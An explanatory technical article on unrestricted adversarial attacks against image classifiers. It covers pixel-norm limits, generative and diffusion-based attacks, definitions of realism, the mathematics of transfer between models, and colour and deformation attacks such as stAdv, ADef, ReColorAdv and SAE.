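# Freedom versus photorealism in unrestricted adversarial attacks on images

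## What unrestricted adversarial images are

An unrestricted adversarial image is a picture that someone has changed so that an image classifier mislabels it but people still name its subject correctly, with no numerical limit on how much the pixel values may change. An image classifier is a model, nearly always a neural network, that takes a grid of pixel values and returns a confidence for each label on a fixed list, with the highest-confidence label as its answer. An attacker might recolour a wall, roughen a surface or bend an outline, as long as the result still passes for an ordinary photograph. Researchers disagree about how much of this freedom an attacker must give up to keep the picture looking real.

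### Classifiers, pixel limits and transfer

An adversarial example is an input altered so that a model misclassifies it while a person would still give it the correct label. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) trace interest in such inputs to work by Szegedy and colleagues, who slightly changed the pixels of pictures that a leading classifier had labelled correctly. The classifier then gave the altered pictures different labels, though they typically looked the same to a human.

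The simplest attack is the Fast Gradient Sign Method, which *Adversarially Guided Diffusion for LiDAR Range Image Synthesis* (2026) gives as x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y)). Here x is the image, y its true label and L the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The attacker works out whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the loss, then moves the value by a small amount ε in that direction. Projected gradient descent, a stronger method, repeats this step many times and brings the image back within the limit whenever a step takes it outside.

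That limit is usually an Lp norm, which reduces the difference between two images to a single number. If the pixel values differ by d₁, d₂ and so on, the Lp norm is (Σ|dᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p). Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, list the common versions: L0 counts the changed pixels, L2 is the straight-line distance, and L∞ is the largest single change.

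The choice of norm determines which changes to an image count as small. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels holds 150,528 values, each from 0 to 1. A typical limit for ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, is an L∞ distance of 16/255, or about 0.063, which *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) uses. An attack that shifts every value by 16/255 stays within this limit, although it changes every pixel and has an L2 distance of about 24.3. Turning one black pixel white has an L2 distance of only 1.7, but its L∞ distance is 1, about sixteen times the limit.

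Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the target model's architecture, parameters and gradients, while in a black-box attack the attacker has none of these. Some black-box attackers query the target repeatedly and use its outputs to adjust the next image. Others craft the image on a surrogate, a model whose internals they can access, and rely on transfer, meaning that the image also fools a target they did not use to make it. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) defines this last setting strictly, allowing no queries to the target while the attacker crafts the image.

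The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the percentage of attacked images that the model misclassifies. Studies differ in which images they count. *Content-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attack* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) counts every misclassified image, including those the classifier would get wrong without an attack. Unmodified photographs therefore have an average ASR of 6.83% across ten classifiers. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) excludes these errors by keeping only images that all the surrogate and target systems classify correctly before the attack. It also warns that a convenient choice of surrogate can inflate the apparent transfer rate.

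### Why researchers dropped the pixel limit

The pixel limit is a poor proxy for human perception. Sharif and colleagues asked 399 people to label small pictures, giving different groups different versions. People correctly labeled 91% of untouched thumbnails of animals and vehicles. Their accuracy was 79% on adversarial versions within an L∞ distance of 0.1 that were designed to stay subtle. When the researchers made the images look as different as they could within the same limit, accuracy fell to 36%. The effect was stronger with handwritten digits. A team member edited under 5% of the pixels by hand, on average, and people then identified the original digit only 3% of the time.

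These images were 28 or 32 pixels a side, and 0.1 is a looser limit than 16/255, so the figures do not apply directly to full-sized photographs. They do show that two pictures can look different even when the norm of the change between them is small. Pictures can also look alike when the norm is large. Gilmer and colleagues point out that shifting a whole image sideways by one pixel is a subtle change to a person but, for most images, a large one in any Lp norm. Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues (2019), in *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification*, built a database of human judgements of attacked images and report that Lp norms do not correlate with what people see.

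A second complaint is that pixel noise resembles nothing a camera would record. Chen and colleagues argue that it differs systematically from the noise of the natural world, so that the resulting images are unlike the hard cases a classifier meets in use. Gilmer and colleagues get to a similar place from the side of security. They looked for a real system whose attacker would need a change nobody could detect, and could not find a compelling one. Someone who streams a pirated boxing match past a copyright filter can crop the picture or film a television screen, and the audience will put up with it. (By the same reasoning, plenty of attackers have no need of realism either.)

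The most successful defence has been adversarial training, in which developers attack their own model during training and teach it the right answers for the attacked images. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) trained 48 models this way on a 100-class subset of ImageNet and tested them on attacks they had not trained against: warping, simulated fog and snow, distortions of JPEG compression, a patterned noise, and pixel noise under a different norm. A score of 100 equals the best accuracy achieved by training against the attack being tested. A model trained against L∞ noise with a limit of 16 (pixel values run to 255) scored 89.1 against L∞ noise and averaged 37.5 on the unforeseen attacks. A model trained with a limit of 4 scored lower on L∞ noise, at 72.1, but higher on the unforeseen attacks, at 42.3. Both were better protected against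 unforeseen attacks than a model with no adversarial training, which averaged only 14.0. Past a certain point, though, training against stronger L∞ noise improved resistance to that noise but reduced average resistance to the other attacks.

Work on pixel-limited attacks has continued. *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* (2026) tests L∞ limits from 2/255 to 32/255, but it separately measures how visible the changes are instead of inferring this from the limit.

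### From invented digits to altered photographs

Two proposals from 2018 gave unrestricted adversarial examples their name. In *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018) defined one as any realistic-looking image x for which o(x) ≠ f(x), where f(x) is the classifier's answer and o(x) is the label a human would give. This definition doesn't mention an original picture, so their attack generates images from scratch with a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of networks in which one makes images and the other tries to tell them from real ones. The attacker picks a class, say the digit 7, and searches the generator's random inputs for ones that produce images the target classifier gets wrong but a second classifier still labels as 7. The search stays near a random starting point so that the results vary.

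Song and colleagues tried this on a defence with a mathematical certificate, which guaranteed that pixel changes of up to 0.1 could fool it on at most 5.8% of images. Every generated image fooled the defence by design, so they tested whether people still saw the intended digit. By majority vote of five online workers, people did for 88.8% of all the images, but for only 57.3% of images of the digit 1. Song and colleagues note that the certificate remains valid because it covers only small pixel changes. The human vote matters because, as *AT-GAN* (2019) argues, agreement from a second classifier cannot ensure that an image looks realistic to a person.

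Later that year Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018), in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, proposed a contest on the same principle. Defenders would submit a model that answers "bird" or "bicycle", or abstains. Attackers would have full access to the model and could submit any image. They would win if every human judge agreed that the image unambiguously showed a bird or a bicycle and the model confidently gave the other answer. A single such image would break a defence, and the main prize was for a defence that survived 90 days. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019) reports a model that reached 95% accuracy on this task while abstaining on a fifth of the images. That test used a fixed attack combined with shifts and rotations, which is much easier to prepare for than attackers who can submit any image.

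Later attacks mostly start from a real photograph instead of random numbers, and many replace the GAN with a diffusion model, which produces better images. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) describes how a diffusion model is trained to remove noise. Developers add a little random noise to a clean image at each of many steps, and a network learns to reverse the process. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) notes that Stable Diffusion is based on latent diffusion models, which work on a latent instead of on pixels. A latent is a compressed set of numbers that an encoder computes from the image and a decoder turns back into a picture. After t steps of added noise, the latent is zₜ = √αₜ · z₀ + √(1−αₜ) · ε, where z₀ is the clean latent, ε is random noise and αₜ falls towards zero as t grows. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise, uses the network to estimate the noise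 in it, removes a portion, and repeats this for some tens of steps before decoding the result. To steer the picture towards a text prompt, the network makes one estimate with the prompt and one with an empty prompt at every step, and the program multiplies the difference between them, by 7.5 in Stable Diffusion's default setting.

Inversion works in the other direction, starting from a real photograph and finding a latent from which the model will reproduce it. In the DDIM sampling method, each denoising step follows a fixed formula, which can be run backwards from the clean latent to a noisy one if the steps are small. Each backward step adds a slight error, and the exaggerated prompt magnifies these errors until the reconstruction has visible flaws. Chen and colleagues use an existing remedy. They first run the backward pass without exaggeration and record the latent at each step. Then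 they adjust the null-text embedding, the list of numbers that represents the empty prompt, separately for each step until ordinary denoising with the full factor of 7.5 retraces the recorded path. The attacker now has a latent that yields the original photograph, and can alter that latent rather than the pixels altered in older attacks.

### What "realistic" can mean

Without a pixel limit, unrestricted attacks need another criterion for which images are acceptable, and the word "realistic" covers at least four. Photorealism means that the image looks like a real photograph, whether or not it resembles the original. Fidelity means closeness to the original image. Label preservation means that people still give the altered image the original's correct label. Imperceptibility means that people rate altered images as no more modified than real ones.

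Suppose the original is a snapshot of a red fire engine outside a station, and an attack returns a crisp picture of a yellow fire engine on a country road. The result looks like a photograph, everyone calls it a fire engine, and a viewer who never saw the snapshot has no reason to suspect tampering, but it fails on fidelity. If the attack had only turned the red paint a blotchy violet, fidelity would be fairly high and people would still call it a fire engine, but most viewers would guess that someone had edited the picture.

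Which test matters depends on what the attacker wants. In the scenarios that Gilmer and colleagues describe, a harasser trying to get a compromising photograph past a filter must keep the person in it recognisable, whereas a spammer only has to deliver the advertisement and can build the image from scratch.

Two automated scores, LPIPS and FID, recur in this literature, and lower values of both mean greater similarity. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) explains that LPIPS passes two images through a neural network, normalises the network's internal activations and measures how far they differ, using weights fitted to human judgements of similarity. FID compares two sets of images by the distance between the distributions of their features in the Inception network. LPIPS is therefore relevant to fidelity, while FID is commonly used as a proxy for photorealism. Neither score directly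 tests whether people would still give the image the same label or think it looks edited.

Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, a framework for testing attacked images on human viewers, turn these loose requirements into a definition. They assume an original image x with exactly one correct label, which the model gets right, and a transformation that no Lp limit on the pixels characterises. The altered image x′ is an unrestricted adversarial example if it meets three conditions:

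- Semantic preservation: the label that people most often give x′ is the one they most often give x.
- Attack success: the model gives x′ some other label.
- Imperceptibility within a tolerance: |E[R(x′)] − E[R(x)]| ≤ Δ, where R is a human rating of how modified an image looks and E is the average.

Viewers rate each image from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real), and Fazlija and colleagues set Δ at 0.2. Because the last condition compares averages, in practice it applies to an attack as a whole rather than to any single image. Altered images would also fail if people rated them as clearly more real than the originals.

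The definition deliberately omits photorealism. Many ImageNet photographs are old, badly lit or low in resolution, and an altered image with the same faults matches its source even if it falls short of an ideal photograph. The definition doesn't require fidelity either, except that the altered image must keep its label. It excludes Song's invented digits, because they have no original, but includes attacks that limit the size of changes in the latent but not in the pixels.

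Chen and colleagues instead argue that an ideal attack should keep images photorealistic and the changes imperceptible, should be able to change many kinds of content, such as texture and colour, without changing the meaning, and should transfer well between models. They combine imperceptibility and photorealism into one requirement in their paper, but mention only photorealism in their conference slides. In their formal statement, the attacker maximises the classifier's loss on condition that the image "is natural", but they give no formula for natural.

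SCOOTER's definition does not require varied content, so an attack that only ever shifts hues could qualify. Requiring varied content is a demand for freedom, the range of changes an attack may make, including which attributes it may change, how many values it may adjust and how far each may move. Chen and colleagues contend that earlier attacks kept their images realistic by giving up freedom, changing only a hand-picked attribute or making minor edits, and that this made them transfer less well. They propose using the natural-image manifold, the supposed low-dimensional set of all realistic images, which they approximate with a generative model trained on millions of photographs. They argue that an attack that stays within this set should be free to change colour, texture and shape together and still produce an image that looks like a photograph.

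## The formal argument that realism costs freedom

Part of Chen and colleagues' argument against earlier attacks is mathematical and holds for any classifier and any photograph. The rest, including everything they say about transfer, depends on the particular models.

An unrestricted attack is a constrained optimisation problem, in which the attacker looks for the most damaging image among those that meet some condition. Chen and colleagues write it as

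max L(F(x′), y), subject to "x′ is natural",

where x′ is the altered image, F the classifier, y the original label and L the loss. Hosseini and Poovendran (2018), in *Semantic Adversarial Examples*, use a different condition. They look for an image x′ with Ω(x′) = Ω(x) and F(x′) ≠ F(x), where Ω stands for human vision. Chen's condition asks for realism and leaves out the label, while Ω covers the label and leaves out realism, which Hosseini and Poovendran add as a separate wish for smooth, natural-looking images.

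Neither condition has a formula. A program that computed Ω would be a perfect image classifier, and no adversarial example could fool it. Realism is no easier to compute. Theis (2024), in *What makes an image realistic?*, argues that a good generative model cannot by itself tell realistic data from unrealistic data, and describes an ideal test called a universal critic. *The Rate-Distortion-Perception Trade-Off with Algorithmic Realism* (2025) develops the idea. An ordinary critic is a program that scores how atypical an image is. The universal critic combines the scores of every critic a computer could run, so an image that satisfies it roughly satisfies them all, but no computer can calculate the universal critic itself.

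Attackers therefore replace the condition with a set S(x) of all the images that the attack may make from the photograph x. They choose a set whose members they trust to look natural and keep their label. Hosseini and Poovendran's attack, SAE, shifts the hue and saturation of all pixels by the same amounts, on the grounds that people name objects by their shape more than by their colour. For a pixel-limited attack, S(x) contains every image within the limit.

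### Why a larger set cannot hurt on the surrogate

Suppose the attacker adds some changes to the set S, giving a larger set S′. The highest loss in S′ is at least as high as the highest loss in S, because S′ still contains everything in S.

Combining two kinds of change can also produce images that neither kind allows alone. Laidlaw and Feizi (2019) prove this in *Functional Adversarial Attacks* for greyscale images when one attack adds a little noise to each pixel and the other makes the whole image lighter or darker. For example, two pixels might have brightness 0.5 and 0.8, with noise limited to 0.05 and lightening or darkening limited to 20%. Darkening by 20% gives 0.40 and 0.64, and adding 0.05 of noise to the first pixel gives 0.45 and 0.64. Noise alone could not lower the second pixel by 0.16. Darkening alone could not produce this result because it multiplies both pixels by the same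 factor, and here the factors are 0.9 and 0.8.

Their experiments mostly agree with the theory. They attacked classifiers of CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny colour photographs in ten classes, by recolouring the images, adding pixel noise, moving pixels slightly, and using every combination of these. One classifier, trained to resist noise, was 59.2% accurate under recolouring, 53.6% under noise, 26.6% under movement and 5.7% under all three together.

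But the inequality is about the best image in the set, which an attacker still has to find. Against a classifier trained on recolouring and noise, movement alone reduced accuracy to 2.7%, while the triple attack reduced it only to 4.6%. The triple attack could have made every image that movement alone made, so its search must have missed some that fooled the classifier. A larger set is harder to search, which can cancel its advantage in practice.

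The inequality also helps to separate two reasons an attacker does worse. Let N(x) be the set of images that look natural and keep the label of x. An attacker restricted to N(x) can do no better than one who may submit any image, and the difference is due to realism. Since nobody can write N(x) down, careful designers choose a smaller set S(x) that they believe lies inside it, and any further shortfall is due to their caution. Chen and colleagues object to this second shortfall, which a better description of N(x) could reduce. They don't show that realism itself now restricts the attacker less. Enlarging S(x) past the edge of N(x) also raises the loss, but only because some of the new images are unacceptable.

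### A worked example

How much an attacker gains from changing extra attributes depends on how the limits on them combine. Suppose the surrogate scores the correct label 0.6 higher than the next-best label. This lead is its margin, and the surrogate errs once the margin falls below zero. Suppose also that one unit of change in colour lowers the margin by 0.4, in texture by 0.5, and in shape by 0.3, and that these rates are constant and the effects add up.

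An attacker who may change only one attribute by one unit can remove at most 0.5, by choosing texture, and fails because the attack needs 0.6. If the attacker may change each of the three attributes by one unit, the changes together remove 0.4 + 0.5 + 0.3 = 1.2, twice the amount needed.

Separate budgets allow three times as much total change, though, so the comparison is a little unfair. Under a stricter rule, the three attributes share one Euclidean budget, so the squares of their changes can add up to at most 1. The best attack changes each attribute in proportion to its sensitivity, by about 0.57, 0.71 and 0.42 units. This removes √(0.4² + 0.5² + 0.3²) ≈ 0.707, which is still enough.

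These are instances of a general formula that *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) uses for pixel changes. If the loss is roughly linear near the image, an attacker with budget ε can increase it by at most ε times a norm of the gradient, and the type of budget determines which norm. Separate budgets give the sum of the sensitivities, and a Euclidean budget gives the square root of the sum of their squares. If the three changes must add up to 1, the formula gives the largest single sensitivity, 0.5. The attacker then does best by changing only texture, and gains nothing from being free to change the other attributes.

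Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, prove a similar result for an attacker who uses a fraction β of the budget on one kind of pixel noise and the remaining 1 − β on another. Against a linear classifier, mixing the two does no better than choosing the more damaging kind for each image. But in the simple statistical model they study, mixing noise with small rotations and shifts does better, even against a linear classifier. They report the same difference in neural networks trained on real images. So the benefit of adding an attribute depends on whether it is a different sort of change or a variation on the first.

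Letting the attacker change more attributes may even make an image more realistic. With texture alone, the attacker would need 1.2 units of change to bring the margin to zero. With all three attributes, changes of 0.48, 0.60 and 0.36 are enough, so the texture changes only half as much. Laidlaw and Feizi found a similar effect with recolouring and noise. At a given attack strength, a combination of the two produced the images with the lowest LPIPS distance from their originals. LPIPS measures fidelity to the original rather than photorealism, but the result is evidence against a simple opposition between freedom and looking unaltered.

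### Why the result does not carry over to transfer

Now suppose the attacker sends the same images to a target that is just as sensitive to colour, at 0.4, but much less sensitive to texture and shape, at 0.1 each.

| Change, crafted on the surrogate | Margin removed on surrogate | Margin removed on target |
|---|---|---|
| Colour only, 1 unit | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Texture only, 1 unit | 0.50 | 0.10 |
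| Shape only, 1 unit | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| All three, shared Euclidean budget of 1 | 0.71 | 0.34 |
| All three, separate budgets of 1 | 1.20 | 0.60 |

The shared mixture is much more effective than colour alone on the surrogate, but less effective on the target. If the target's margin were 0.37, colour alone would fool it and the mixture would not. The attacker put most of the budget into texture, which the target hardly uses. Separate budgets help here because every change pushes the target toward a wrong answer. If the texture change had strengthened the target's correct answer by 0.3, the total effect would have been 0.4 − 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.2, half the effect of colour alone.

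The table also supports mixing attributes. An attacker who can see only the surrogate has no reason to pick colour. The obvious single choice is texture, which removes 0.10 on the target, compared with 0.34 for the mixture. Spreading the change over several attributes protects against a bad guess, but it doesn't guarantee better transfer.

Demontis and colleagues show that, in the linear case with a Euclidean budget, the damage to the target as a fraction of what an attacker with full access could do is the cosine of the angle between the two models' gradients. In the example, full access would allow damage of √(0.4² + 0.1² + 0.1²) ≈ 0.42, and the mixture achieves 0.34, so the cosine is 0.8. They also list two other influences, which are how large the target's gradients are and how much retraining the surrogate on different data changes its loss.

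Gradient similarity does not fully explain transfer. *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates* (2020) finds that models with more similar gradients transfer better in every pair it tests, but for many pairs the similarity stayed high late in training, after transfer had peaked. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2023) also links transfer to the smoothness of the surrogate. In addition, the linear approximation is most reliable for small changes, and an unrestricted attack might change half the image. The example therefore shows that more freedom can reduce transfer, but not how often it does.

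### Why counting adjustable numbers misleads

The number of values an attack can adjust is an imperfect measure of its freedom. SAE adjusts two, one shift for hue and one for saturation. An attack on the pixels of a 224 by 224 image adjusts 150,528. Stable Diffusion represents a 512 by 512 image with a latent of 64 by 64 positions and four values per position, or 16,384 values in all.

By this measure pixel noise is by far the freest attack, yet with a typical limit it cannot turn a red fire engine yellow, which SAE can do with one number. The recolouring attack of Laidlaw and Feizi defines a new colour at each point of a 16 by 32 by 32 grid of colours. With three values per point, it has 49,152 adjustable numbers, three times as many as the Stable Diffusion latent, but it can only change colour.

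The number of adjustable values also predicts success poorly. When Chen and colleagues crafted images on ResNet-50, a common image classifier, SAE fooled that model on 88.0% of images by adjusting two values. Their own Adversarial Content Attack (ACA), which searches the latents of Stable Diffusion, fooled it on 88.3%. The two attacks differ much more in transfer, but the number of adjustable values cannot explain a gap in transfer.

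The argument depends on which images each attack can produce, and the nested-set result applies only when one attack's set of images contains the other's. SAE can turn grass violet with a strong hue shift, and there is no reason to think that a small change to ACA's latent would do the same. However, ACA can bend an outline, which SAE can never do. Neither set contains the other, so the inequality can't be used to predict whether ACA or SAE should do better.

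### The manifold argument

Chen and colleagues want a set of images that is both large and trustworthy. They expect a generative model's outputs to form such a set because the model serves as a proxy for the natural-image manifold. They add that the classifier has fitted the distribution of this manifold, so images found there could produce a strong attack.

The argument is weakest where it links the manifold of natural images to the outputs of a generator. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) notes that researchers often call the set of all images a generator can produce the "data manifold". *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026), which concerns attacks that reconstruct private training data, distinguishes the two and calls the generator's manifold only "hopefully similar" to that of the data.

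Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, examined the gap between the true manifold and a learned one directly. They built a dataset by shifting, shearing, scaling and rotating letters from 1,000 fonts, so they knew the true manifold exactly. They then trained generators on this dataset and attacked a classifier through both the true manifold and the learned generators. Attacks on the true manifold always produced properly transformed letters, while attacks through a learned generator sometimes produced misshapen ones. On photographs of faces, most of the attacked images were not very realistic. Stable Diffusion is far better than those generators, so the gap is now smaller, but it still exists.

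Diffusion models pose a further difficulty, because being a possible output of the model does little to guarantee that an image is realistic. In Stable Diffusion, the starting noise has as many values as the finished latent, and if the steps are small enough, the DDIM formula pairs each starting noise with exactly one finished latent, and vice versa. Practically every latent therefore corresponds to some starting noise, including latents that decode to nonsense. The model normally makes realistic pictures because it starts from typical random noise. An attack that alters the noise keeps this advantage only as long as the altered noise still resembles typical random noise.

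A perfectly realistic image may no longer belong to its original class. A path along the manifold can lead from a handwritten 5 to a handwritten 6, and every image along it may look like real handwriting. Stutz and colleagues therefore define an on-manifold adversarial example as one that the model misclassifies although the original label y remains the most probable under the true data distribution, meaning that p(y|x′) > p(y′|x′) for every other label y′. To enforce this, they trained a separate generator for each class. Hosseini and Poovendran had already excluded some GAN-made images from their own definition because the images looked natural but could belong to another class. Stable Diffusion covers all classes at once, so Chen and colleagues rely on an automatic caption, a penalty on pixel differences and a limit on the latent to keep the subject the same. They acknowledge that it sometimes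 changes anyway.

An attack can also inflate its transfer rate by changing what the image shows. Turning a goldfinch into a convincing house finch raises the loss on every accurate bird classifier, so maximising the loss can push the image in that direction. A study that counts every answer except "goldfinch" as an error would then report almost perfect transfer, even though the classifiers were right. High transfer is good evidence for an attack only if people still give the images their original label.

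Stutz and colleagues also give a reason to doubt that a classifier's fit to the manifold helps the attacker. Suppose the classifier does well on natural images, so that its loss is about the same at x and at all nearby points on the manifold. A small step in any direction along the manifold then leaves the loss unchanged, so the gradient has no component along the manifold and must point straight off it. The fastest way to raise the loss is therefore to leave the set of natural images, and an attack that stays within that set cannot use its most effective steps.

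Their measurements fit the argument. For ordinary pixel-limited adversarial examples on the font data, the nearest image they found on the true manifold was almost always the original letter, as one would expect if the attack had moved at right angles to the manifold. On-manifold examples were much harder to obtain. As they trained classifiers on more images, from 250 up to 40,000, test error fell and on-manifold attacks succeeded less often, while ordinary attacks worked about as well as before. They conclude that on-manifold adversarial examples are generalisation errors, meaning mistakes on realistic inputs that the classifier should have learned to handle.

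These were small classifiers of small images, and the argument fails wherever the loss varies along the manifold. ImageNet classifiers make many mistakes on real photographs, which an attacker can look for. Different models may well share these mistakes, which would help attacks transfer between them, though Stutz and colleagues did not set out to show this. On their account, ACA would succeed because classifiers have fitted the manifold imperfectly, and it should find fewer adversarial images as classifiers improve.

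### A limit on the latent is still a limit

Attacks that work inside a generator don't limit changes to pixels, but they usually limit changes to the latent. Stutz and colleagues allowed each latent value to move by at most 0.3, and ACA allows at most 0.1. Fazlija and colleagues, whose definition includes such attacks, call for more study of the attacks' drawbacks. The limit on the latent makes S(x), as defined above, smaller, and its designers trust what remains in the set.

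The generator also restricts the attack. *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2026) points out that the images from a generator with k latent values form a set of at most k dimensions, and an attack confined to that set cannot search outside it. The paper proposes taking the visual difference produced by a change of latent and adding it to the original photograph. According to the paper, the possible differences lie in a space of 2k dimensions. The resulting image need not be one the generator could have made, so the attack gains freedom by loosening the guarantee on which the manifold argument depends.

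It is uncertain whether limiting the size of a latent perturbation preserves the image's label. Stutz and colleagues consider a norm on the manifold much more meaningful than one on pixels, and their class-specific generators support this view. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* counters that distances and directions between latents do not reflect the true relations between the images.

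*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) proves that finding an aligned distance between images is as hard as solving the classification task. A distance is aligned if every image with the same true label as x is closer to x than any image with a different label. With such a distance, one could classify a new image perfectly by copying the label of its nearest labelled example. The proof covers any distance between images, including one that compares their latents.

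With a misaligned distance, no limit can separate changes that preserve the true label from changes that alter it. A tight limit excludes some label-preserving changes that might fool the model, which are called failures of sensitivity. A loose limit admits changes that alter the true label, and a model trained to ignore everything within the limit will miss them. Tramèr and colleagues call these failures of invariance. In their example, pasting a pineapple over a goldfinch in a photograph changes the image by an L2 distance of 19, yet random noise of the same size is invisible.

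They then tested a handwritten-digit classifier that was mathematically guaranteed to be at least 87% accurate when an attacker changed each pixel by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. One of the researchers edited 50 digits by hand within that limit, trying to turn each into a different digit. For 88% of the edited digits, at least 70% of the human judges agreed on a new label. The classifier mostly kept the old labels, as the guarantee required, so its labels matched the judges' on only 12% of the edited digits.

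## Attacks that change only colour, texture or shape

No program can pick out the natural-looking images, so early unrestricted attacks each change a chosen attribute and include a safeguard meant to keep the picture realistic. Some keep the change small. Some follow rules about what may change, for example that skin must keep its colour. Others take their colours or textures from real photographs, using a trained network or a library of colour statistics. Several attacks combine these safeguards, any of which can fail.

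The attacks date from 2018 to 2022, and their designers tested them on classifiers that are now old. The success rates are still useful for comparing attacks, or versions of one attack, within the same paper, but not for judging how well the attacks work on current classifiers.

### Keeping the change small

Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples*, proposed stAdv, which moves pixels instead of altering their values. Each position (u, v) in the new image takes its colour from a slightly displaced point in the original:

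x′(u, v) = x(u + Δu, v + Δv)

If that point falls between pixels, the attack blends the four nearest ones. An optimiser adjusts the displacements of all the pixels together to minimise a sum of two terms. One is positive until the classifier prefers the label that the attacker wants. The other, with a weight of 0.05, penalises uneven movement:

L_flow = Σ √((Δu_p − Δu_q)² + (Δv_p − Δv_q)²), over adjacent pixels p and q

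Suppose one pixel moves 0.5 to the right and its neighbour moves 0.2 to the right and 0.4 up. Their movements differ by 0.3 horizontally and 0.4 vertically, so the pair adds 0.5 to the penalty. Two pixels that move together add nothing. The penalty therefore discourages ripples and tears, but the attack could slide the whole picture sideways without any penalty.

Xiao and colleagues gave the attack full access to the classifier. On MNIST's handwritten digits, it succeeded at least 99.9% of the time against three small networks. On CIFAR-10, it fooled two larger networks on 99.6% and 98.8% of images. They show examples for ImageNet but give no success rate. Against networks with adversarial training against pixel noise, stAdv succeeded 28% to 50% of the time, while two pixel-based attacks never exceeded 9% on MNIST or 23% on CIFAR-10. That comparison somewhat favours stAdv, because the pixel-based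 attacks had to stay within a fixed limit and stAdv had only a penalty.

Alaifari, Alberti and Gauksson (2018), in *ADef*, did limit the deformation, counting an attack as successful only if no pixel moves more than three pixels. Their method computes the gap between the classifier's score for the correct label and its score for a wrong one, and estimates how much a small movement at each pixel would narrow it. It takes the smallest set of movements that should close the gap, smooths them with a Gaussian filter so that neighbouring pixels move alike, deforms the image, and repeats until the label changes. Moving pixels within a patch of flat colour has no effect, so the deformation is concentrated along edges. Xiao and colleagues saw the same pattern in their images.

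ADef succeeded on 98.9% of the ImageNet validation photographs that the Inception-v3 classifier had labelled correctly, and on 99.8% of those that ResNet-101 had, typically after about four rounds. The largest distance any pixel moved in an image averaged only 0.6 of a pixel. But the largest change in any pixel value averaged about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, roughly three times the common L∞ limit of 16/255.

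Smoother deformations look more like a natural bend in the object, but they have to be larger. ADef fooled Inception-v3 on 99.1% of images without smoothing, but on 67.5% with the widest filter that Alaifari and colleagues tried. Part of the drop comes from the three-pixel limit, which they think may be too strict for smooth movements.

On small images the same limit can be too loose. Three pixels are 1% of the width of a 299-pixel photograph but more than a tenth of the width of a 28-pixel digit. Alaifari and colleagues noticed that some deformed digits had acquired features of the target class. For example, the top of a 4 had begun to curve like the top of a 9.

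ReColorAdv, the recolouring attack of Laidlaw and Feizi, applies the idea of a small, smooth change to colour. It replaces every pixel of colour c with the colour f(c), using one function f for the whole image. Two pixels that match in the original therefore still match afterwards, which helps to preserve outlines and shading. A colour has three coordinates, each scaled to run from 0 to 1, and none may change by more than a set amount:

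|f(c)ᵢ − cᵢ| ≤ εᵢ, for i = 1, 2, 3

Laidlaw and Feizi define f, which maps each colour to a new one, on a grid of colours and interpolate between the grid points. They add a penalty, Σ ‖(f(g) − g) − (f(h) − h)‖ over neighbouring grid points g and h, so that similar colours shift in similar ways. For example, if green pixels become lighter, yellow-green ones should too. They optimise the values of f by gradient descent and, after each step, clip any colour shift that exceeds the limit.

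These precautions depend on how the attacker measures colour. Laidlaw and Feizi mostly used CIELUV, a colour space in which the distance between two colours roughly matches how different they look, and set each ε to 0.06. When they used ordinary red, green and blue values instead, the attack left bright green blotches. They also made the grid coarser in the brightness direction, because with too many levels of brightness the attack might turn the light parts of a white car green and the dark parts purple.

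On CIFAR-10, ReColorAdv reduced the accuracy of a ResNet-32 classifier from 92.2% to 3.0%. A classifier that converted every image to greyscale was also vulnerable, with accuracy falling from 88.3% to 4.1%, because f can alter brightness as well as hue.

Adversarial Color Enhancement (ACE), which Zhao, Liu and Larson published in 2020, uses a simpler function. *Semantically Adversarial Learnable Filters* (2020) describes it as a piecewise-linear colour filter with K pieces. It works much like the "curves" tool in photo-editing software, but with straight segments instead of a smooth curve. The filter is differentiable, as *ALA* (2022) notes, so the attacker can tune it with the classifier's gradients. *Natural Color Fool* (2022) points out that ACE treats the three colour channels independently, whereas ReColorAdv can make the change in one channel depend on the others.

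Yuan and colleagues ran ACE on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with ResNet-18 as the surrogate. It fooled the surrogate on 99.4% of them but fooled VGG-19 on only 26.0%, and VGG-19 misclassified 11.4% even without an attack. An attack that changes images only modestly can therefore succeed almost every time on the model it was made for but transfer poorly to other models.

### Rules about what people notice

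SAE follows from a rule about human vision. Hosseini and Poovendran reasoned that because people name objects by shape, an attacker can change the colours a great deal as long as the pattern of light and dark stays in place. They describe each pixel by its hue H (a position on the colour wheel), its saturation S (how vivid the colour is) and its value V (the largest of its red, green and blue components), and change the whole image with two numbers:

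H′ = (H + δ_H) mod 1

S′ = S + δ_S, clipped to between 0 and 1

V′ = V

Shifting every pixel's hue by one sixth of the colour wheel turns a red fire engine yellow, green grass cyan and blue sky magenta.

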